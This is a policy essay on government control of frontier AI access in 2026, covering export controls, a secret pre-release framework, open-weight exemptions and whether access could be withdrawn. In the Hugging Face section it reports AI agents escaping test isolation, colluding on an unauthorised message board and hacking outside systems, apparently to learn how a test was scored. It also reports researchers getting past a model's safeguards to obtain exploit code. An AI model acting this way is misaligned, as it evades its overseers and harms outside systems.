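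The order also widens access somewhat by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence, including covered models where appropriate. It sets up a clearinghouse, later named Gold Eagle, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

### Who gets a new model first

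Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline. On June 26, while those models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch by July 8.

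*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. A June 26 essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done* (2026), had likewise described the system as involuntary pre-approval.

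In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the government was choosing which organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of its programme, Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the members of Daybreak. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future rollouts. A White House official denied this and told CNBC that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

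Government records give some support to CNBC's sources. On October 30, the government gave a court opponent a list of documents it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the list includes 28 messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The names came from customer lists that the government treats as confidential, so the companies may have proposed all of them, and the list of withheld documents does not show whether officials ever refused one. But if officials were clearing partners, the companies were not deciding the scope of a release on their own.

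### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most alarming incident of the summer began in an OpenAI cybersecurity test. Between July 9 and 13, two of the company's models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, according to a Hugging Face analysis reported by Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. OpenAI was running many copies of the models as separate agents and thought it had isolated them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model in its defence, according to ITPro's *Big tech faces an adapt or die predicament*.

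Alexander cites the reaction to this incident as evidence that governments will panic after a first disaster and ban open weights. The incident itself is poor evidence that wide access causes such disasters, because closed models did the damage while their own developer was running them.

The break-in also came too late to explain most of what the government did. The June order was already five weeks old and had set August 1 as the deadline for a detailed framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By Mitchell's account, OpenAI announced the break-in only in late July, after CNBC's report on who was choosing the partners. Mythos Preview's capability had started the process, and nobody had used it to cause a disaster.

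The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### A framework the public cannot read

On August 4 officials showed the finished framework to staff from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. They did not publish the text, so most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, a developer would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it.

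These logs could help guard against exclusive access, but Davidson and his co-authors want legislators to have such information too. In this case, several senators had to write to the administration to ask how the framework worked.

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text of the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. The suit also seeks the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the system (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework and a draft of the executive order from May, the only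 document the government identified as covering its legal authority. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". By November 6 Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that claim.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. This distinction seems right, because a published hacking test might help developers train their models to stay just below the threshold, whereas publishing the rules for choosing partners would mainly let people check that officials were following them. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) lists even the range of models covered among the unknowns. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner imagines officials giving the Republican Party early access before an election and denying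 it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but the present rules would let them do it in secret.

### The exemption for open models

The framework does not cover open-weight models, and Axios reports that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. A government that mainly feared wide access would probably have restricted these models, since no one can take back published weights.

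*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) suggests two reasons for the exemption: open models did not yet match the best closed ones, and the administration feared that heavy rules would make America lose its lead over China. Neither reason is permanent, and officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models later.

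Chinese open models came closer to being restricted. In July, according to ITPro, Axios reported that the White House might impose conditions or limits on American firms that use them. The large industry coalition behind the July open letter opposed such limits, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the framework meeting. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not banned the models or put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to listed foreign organisations.

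The lobbying may have helped, but the administration had other reasons to hold back. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open models. Companies were also finding their own ways to limit distillation. In October, Anthropic said new defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that copiers could extract. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that such measures made immediate government action less necessary.

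Congress has been considering narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models made by a list of Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, or models derived from them. Neither had become law by mid-October. Both would let private companies keep using Chinese models, although companies that sell to the government might drop them to be safe.

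### Security, trade and rivalry

A rule based on what a model can do is more likely to reflect a security motive than one based on who made it. The NSA's test is based on hacking ability, while the two proposals in Congress depend on the developer's nationality and so would treat a weak Chinese model more harshly than a strong American one. The proposals might still reflect a security motive if officials feared hidden instructions in the weights, but they would also help American suppliers.

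The treatment of allies is clearer evidence of rivalry. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration was keeping allied countries from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. Fear of hackers could justify refusing access to a careless company in an allied country, but it does not easily explain treating access as a way to influence the allies themselves.

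Trade interests sometimes lost, however. The June export controls undermined Trump's own programme for selling American AI abroad, as a former adviser complained in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026). An article in War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable pause pushes foreign customers towards Chinese models.

Leicht's essay *Locked Down* attributes such moves to haste rather than malice. The Center for American Progress is more suspicious, partly because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months before the export controls. The public record does not settle which is right. Even if the officials acted in good faith, their successors could use the same informal power to reward friends or win trade concessions.

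### The European Union and China

The European Union gained formal powers over general-purpose AI models on August 2. The Commission, its executive body, can now evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). These powers may be stronger on paper than those in the American order, but they come from a published law, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court.

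Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. In Europe too, the developers under the most pressure are those that keep their model weights closed.

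China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems' whole life cycle, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements are not yet rules, but Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so a Chinese law against releasing weights could reduce wide access far more than an American ban on using those models.

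### How far control moved

The American record supports a limited version of the claim that dangerous capabilities centralise control. Within eight weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, and without a disaster, a president who opposed AI regulation had signed an order on pre-release testing. Officials were clearing partners before the end of June. But wide access cannot have been the cause, because the models that raised fears were closed. The controls also applied to closed models, which were easier to control because officials could deal with the few companies that made them in a single meeting.

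The government checked whether AI products were safe and also helped decide who got them first. Unlike the government in Hadshar's fictional scenario, it did not take over any company or merge competing projects.

The value of getting a model early depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the government reviews a model for 30 days and its partners then have it for 12 days before others do, the same time GPT-5.6 waited between its limited launch and official approval. The length of tasks AI can handle currently doubles every 3.6 months, so a model 42 days ahead of another can handle tasks about 1.3 times as long. With a doubling every month, the tasks would be about 2.6 times as long. The power to choose early users is therefore modest now but would grow if AI research accelerated.

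Little about this control looks permanent. Any president can revoke the order, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. Even Gold Eagle relied on legal protections due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The secrecy is more worrying, because companies and voters cannot easily contest rules they have not seen. How the courts handle the lawsuit will show whether anyone outside the executive branch can force it to disclose the rules.

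### The next tests of Alexander's prediction

The United States has so far tolerated open-weight models, as Alexander predicts governments will until the models first cause serious harm. This year's two biggest scares don't show whether a ban would follow such harm, because both involved closed models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and researchers used closed models to find October's PHP flaws.

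A good test of Alexander's view would come if investigators showed that attackers had relied on an open-weight model in an attack that killed people or did billions of dollars in damage. If the United States then banned the release of strong open models within about six months, that would be strong evidence that he is right. If the exemption survived, he would probably be wrong, at least about harm on that scale.

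The government might also end the exemption before any such attack, which would take more foresight than he expects. One likely trigger is the release of an open model that passes the NSA's threshold. If open models still trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, as AISI measured, an open model should match Mythos Preview by about the end of this year. The White House's science office also owes Congress an AI plan. Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the office's August strategy did not mention open weights, so the plan may be the first official sign of a change.

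The procurement proposals are a weaker test, since they concern Chinese suppliers and would not restrict private use. Two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts at legal rules for frontier AI. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict dangerous models, including open ones, with public disclosure and review by judges. If Congress passed such a law before the first serious attack, a frightened government could still ban open weights, but it would have to defend the ban in court.

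## Whether a determined ruler or government could take access back

A government could withdraw some kinds of AI access far more easily than others, and hosted access is the easiest. In June 2026, one letter from the US Commerce Department was enough to take Anthropic's two best models offline worldwide for almost three weeks.

### The June shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12 it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department had also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal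 Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon raised the alarm after finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor, and later reported that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration code.

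On June 26 the department let organisations on a trusted list use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

Commerce imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item and takes effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a regulation about items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for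 every foreigner in the world.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the law did not already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreigners can distil a model from its answers and so in effect take it abroad. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later.

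The officials needed no vote, hearing or court order, and Anthropic obeyed within hours although it disagreed. The officials could then restore access to organisations they chose while others waited. Someone trying to consolidate power would gain more from this than from a complete ban, because supporters could keep the best tools while opponents lost them. There is no evidence that anyone in the government planned this, and the controls ended after three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that they were difficult to sustain while comparable AI was available elsewhere. But most coups take less than three weeks, and a newspaper that relied on a hosted model to investigate a disputed election could lose access when it most needed it.

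### Stopping services and new releases

A government needs only power over the provider to cut off a hosted service. The main drawback is lost trust. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as a model that anyone could download and run regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later. They see these launches as responses to the shutdown, but training a model takes longer than a day or two, so the shutdown can only have changed the timing and the advertising. They also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026, though most of that rise must have come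 before June.

A ban on foreign users would also hurt the developer, because some of its own staff would lose access. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The ban would affect fewer people than that, since citizens and permanent residents would be exempt, but it might still shut out some of the people best able to fix the problem.

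After a shutdown, users still have other providers' models, and possibly a distilled version of the one they lost. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reports that on July 22 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. If he is right, some of Fable's ability was outside American control within about six weeks of Fable's launch.

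A government would need power over only a few developers to stop new open releases, but most of the leading ones are Chinese, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). An article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

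Beijing could do much more to stop open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against assuming that Beijing will keep supporting them. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping said countries should encourage open source, but he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. A ban would reduce China's influence over everyone who builds on its models. Lawfare compares that influence to the position of Chinese suppliers in Ethiopia's telecoms network, where the Ethiopian government needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. Even a ban on new releases would leave every earlier model in circulation.

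### Removing copies that people already have

American export law gives the government much less power over published weights than it claimed over Fable. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the rule exempted open-weight models because no one can, in practice, contain weights once a developer has published them. The export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available.

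A new law could require American websites to delete open models. This would cost the government little money but would anger the many companies that use the models. People could still keep and share their own copies. The Kimi K3 file is about 1.56 terabytes, so it fits on a two-terabyte drive, and a home connection of 100 megabits a second can download it in about 35 hours. Anyone who has the file can then pass it directly to others. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had put it on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies but never got them all removed.

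Suppose 1,000 people each keep a copy of a banned model, and the police have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. On average, ten copies would survive, and the chance of the police finding all 1,000 would be about one in 23,000. The same arithmetic would let a regime preserve its constitution for millions of years by storing many copies far apart.

A deletion order could still do damage. Newcomers would have trouble finding a model, and might worry that a stranger had altered any copy they found. Hospitals and newspapers would probably obey the order, so it would affect law-abiding organisations more than criminals.

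### Controlling chips and rented computers

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints, meaning supplies or services that few control and many need. The weights are no longer a chokepoint once thousands of people have them, but the machines that run large models still are. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) similarly notes that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

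Cloud computing is the quickest form of access to control. If a clinic runs its own copy of an open model on rented chips, the cloud company can stop the model within minutes, though the clinic keeps the file. A government that ordered such shutdowns would cost its cloud companies some revenue and drive foreign customers to other suppliers. It might also need a new law, because the doubts about whether remote access counts as an export apply to rented chips too. Anyone who owns enough chips could still run the model on them.

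Controlling the supply of chips requires cooperation between countries. American companies design most AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the advanced ones, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that export controls have made compute China's main constraint, and notes that Chinese founders complained more about the controls than about a lack of money or engineers. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that Chinese models have moved closer to the frontier during three years of restrictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) partly attributes this to more efficient algorithms.

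These claims are compatible, because efficiency and distillation can help a country build a good model, while a shortage of chips limits how many copies it can run and how many experiments it can try. But export controls also give the targeted country a reason to make its own chips. After the United States allowed some exports of the H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, even though it was better than any chip they could get at home.

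Chip controls also leave existing machines running, but they can make a country far less able to resist. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's AI compute and can get no more, while everyone else's compute triples each year, as the world's total did in 2025. The country's share falls to 3.6% after one year and 1.2% after two.

### Punishing possession or use

A government could make it a crime to keep or run certain models. It would then have to find them, which is harder for smaller models. Two servers running Kimi K3 can draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as 16 average American homes, so an electricity company might notice them. An operation with 1,000 copies would need a data centre visible from space. A small model on a laptop leaves almost no trace, and finding it would require informants, searches or monitoring software on every computer.

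In the United States, such a ban would face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. A ruler who controlled the courts would not have to worry about a challenge. He would still lose the economic benefit of the models, unless he exempted businesses he trusted. He would also need police willing to enforce the ban, though AI surveillance could make their work much cheaper.

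A ban on AI models could deter people even if punishment were uncertain. An opposition party has an office, staff and a bank account, so even a small chance of prison might stop it from using a banned model openly. It could use one in secret, but secrecy would make it harder to publish evidence or organise a strike. The people most willing to take the risk might be criminals and terrorists, so a ban could remove many of the checks on a ruler while some of the most dangerous users kept their access.

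### How surviving copies fall behind

A consolidator might not need to find the surviving copies, because old open models gradually become obsolete if nobody releases new ones. The table shows how quickly that would happen if the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months. The frozen model in the table starts out equal to the best public models of November 2026, which could complete 27-hour tasks about half the time.

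| Time frozen | Frontier's advantage | Length of task at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 1 year | 10 times | 270 hours |
| 2 years | 102 times | 2,700 hours |
| 3 years | 1,024 times | 28,000 hours |

After two years, the newest models would be able to do jobs that take a skilled person more than a year of full-time work, while the frozen one would still be limited to jobs that take three or four working days. The later rows are extrapolations, and progress could slow. But open models already start about four months behind, which would make each advantage about twice as large.

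The owners of a frozen model could also improve it by retraining it, writing better software around it or letting it make more attempts. If this doubled its task length every year, the gap after two years would be about 25-fold instead of 102-fold. But their chips would wear out. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, 100 chips would become 59 after five years and 35 after ten.

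Some uses of an old model would survive its obsolescence. A model that can translate a banned book or explain a legal ruling today will still be able to do so in ten years, and correct security proofs would still hold. Obsolescence matters most when the owner of the old model has to compete with the owner of a new one, as in hacking, weapons design or AI research. The consolidator's lead over the old copies also grows only while it keeps improving its own AI, so the lead would stop growing if a regime halted technological progress to keep its values from drifting.

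### Swords, encryption and the internet

Hideyoshi's sword hunt of 1588 is the clearest historical example of a ruler successfully taking weapons away from his subjects. He told farmers in his order that he would use the metal for nails and bolts in the hall of a great Buddha, so their gift would benefit them in the next life. He also gave the practical reason, that armed farmers resisted taxes and rebelled. Local lords collected the weapons, and most had as much reason as Hideyoshi to want farmers unarmed.

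Villagers still had many weapons after the hunt, and later governments let them have guns to protect their crops from animals. In 1637 tens of thousands of rebels, some with firearms, rose in the south-west and held a castle for months. The shogun needed an army of more than 100,000 to defeat them. The rebellion failed because the rebels had no powerful ally and could not replace their food or ammunition. Disarmament lasted because the rulers kept enough control over armies and supplies to defeat anyone who still had weapons.

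American controls on encryption in the 1990s were much less successful. The government treated strong encryption as a munition and usually let companies export only products with weak keys, often 40 bits long. A computer testing a million keys a second could try every 40-bit key in under 13 days. But in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with much stronger encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into computers. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the controls.

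The controls failed because one country was trying to contain something that anyone could copy and run on an ordinary computer, and because its own companies were losing sales. Still, they left many products sold abroad with weak encryption for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick some websites into using the old, weak keys. Open AI models are as easy to copy as PGP was, but the largest ones are much harder to run. An old AI model also falls further behind newer ones every month, whereas an old version of PGP could protect a message against a government with far more computers.

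Governments have had mixed results with national internet shutdowns. Egypt disconnected itself for about five days in January 2011, but protesters kept coming, and President Mubarak resigned two weeks after the shutdown began. Iran cut almost all foreign connections for about a week in November 2019, while its security forces killed hundreds of protesters, and the regime survived. It had spent years building a domestic network, which kept many banks and official services running. The Taliban disconnected Afghanistan for about two days in 2025, disrupting banks and flights.

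A government can shut down the internet quickly because a few companies run the connections, but doing so is expensive because almost everyone depends on them. Iran reduced the cost by preparing a substitute. A consolidator could do the same with AI by giving loyal ministries and companies their own models before cutting off everyone else. An internet shutdown also stops citizens from reaching foreign-hosted models, but a model on a local machine would keep working. It could help people write and plan, though they would struggle to communicate with each other.

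### One state, a coalition or a dominant power

The three precedents suggest that whether access can be taken back depends heavily on how much of the world is already controlled by whoever is withdrawing it. The table compares a single state, a US-led coalition that includes the main chip-producing countries but not China, and a dominant institution.

| Method | One state | Chip-producing coalition | Dominant institution |
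|---|---|---|---|
| Cut hosted services | Its own providers, and foreign ones if it blocks them | Most leading services | All services |
| Stop new releases | Its own developers | American and allied developers, but not Chinese ones | All known developers |
| Remove downloads | Websites at home | Many major websites | All public websites, but not hidden copies |
| Control chips and clouds | Machines at home | Most new chips and rented ones | New chips and all large data centres |
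| Punish use | People at home | People in member countries | Anyone it can watch |

The United States has more power than any other state, but the June shutdown showed how quickly competitors take advantage when it acts alone. A smaller state has even less effect on the rest of the world. Its government could still do great harm at home, because a dictator who wants to rule one country does not need to stop foreigners from using AI.

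A coalition could prevent much of the world from keeping up, but its members would have to agree. Taiwan or the Netherlands might refuse to help an American president use chip controls against his opponents, and could even withhold supplies from him. Withholding supplies would restrain him slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. If China stayed out of the coalition, it could still supply other countries with models and a limited number of chips. If China joined, people outside the agreement would have to rely mostly on machines they already owned. The cooperation against terrorists that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could then deprive peaceful opponents of AI too.

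A dominant institution could use every method at once and would have no foreign competitor to lose business to. Some model files would survive, as some guns survived the sword hunt. But their owners would need a large, hidden source of compute to use them to mount a serious challenge, and the institution could easily watch for that much compute.

### Before and after dominance

Wide access is much more useful for preventing dominance than for reversing it. While several powers are still competing, one that tries to dominate and cuts off access loses customers and allies to the others and warns its opponents. People who already have models and chips can use them to expose the plan or defend themselves. Once one power has won, they become targets for confiscation.

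The warning lasts only until the surviving open models become obsolete. Suppose they remain a useful check until frontier models can do tasks ten times as long. At the current doubling time for task length, open models reach that point when they are 12 months behind. They are already about four months behind, so opponents would have about eight months to act after the last open release. If open models had to stay within a factor of four to be useful, opponents would have only about three months. If task length doubled every month, a four-month lag would already give the leader a 16-fold advantage, and the gap would have passed both limits before the releases stopped.

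Opponents also have to prepare before they know who the consolidator is. In a crisis, a court or newspaper may not have 35 hours to download a model, let alone months to buy the servers. If it has only a hosted account, its access depends on the companies a government would approach first. A consolidator who understood this might avoid an obvious ban and instead leave old models alone, persuade developers to keep new ones private for security reasons, and wait for the public's copies to fall behind. Each delay in releasing a model might look reasonable, so his opponents might never agree on when to resist.

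### How much compute is out of reach

The most useful measurement would be how much AI compute lies beyond any one coalition's control. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about a tenth of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, so an American-led coalition could not control all the compute sold. The amount that neither the American nor the Chinese government could switch off is probably much smaller, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

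To judge whether a ruler or government could take access back, researchers would need to record who owns each large group of chips, who can disable it remotely, how long it could run without imported parts, and which chips are close enough together to train a model. Counting chips by country would give the wrong answer, because an American cloud company may own a data centre in Brazil or Kenya.

Even a small share of the world's AI chips could matter. One per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000. If all of them had the memory of an H200, they could run 12,500 copies of Kimi K3. If they were all in a single data centre, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, on the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI and Horinger. If the largest group contained only 20,000 chips, the same run would take about five months, not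 counting the experiments needed to plan it. If the chips were scattered in groups of 16, their owners could still run today's models but would struggle to build future ones.

Courts, newspapers, hospitals and election offices in several countries could test their dependence on outside providers by working for a month without hosted AI or rented chips. If most could continue with models on their own machines, a repeat of the June shutdown would do them limited harm. Repeating the test each year with a model at least a year old would show how much they still depended on new releases.
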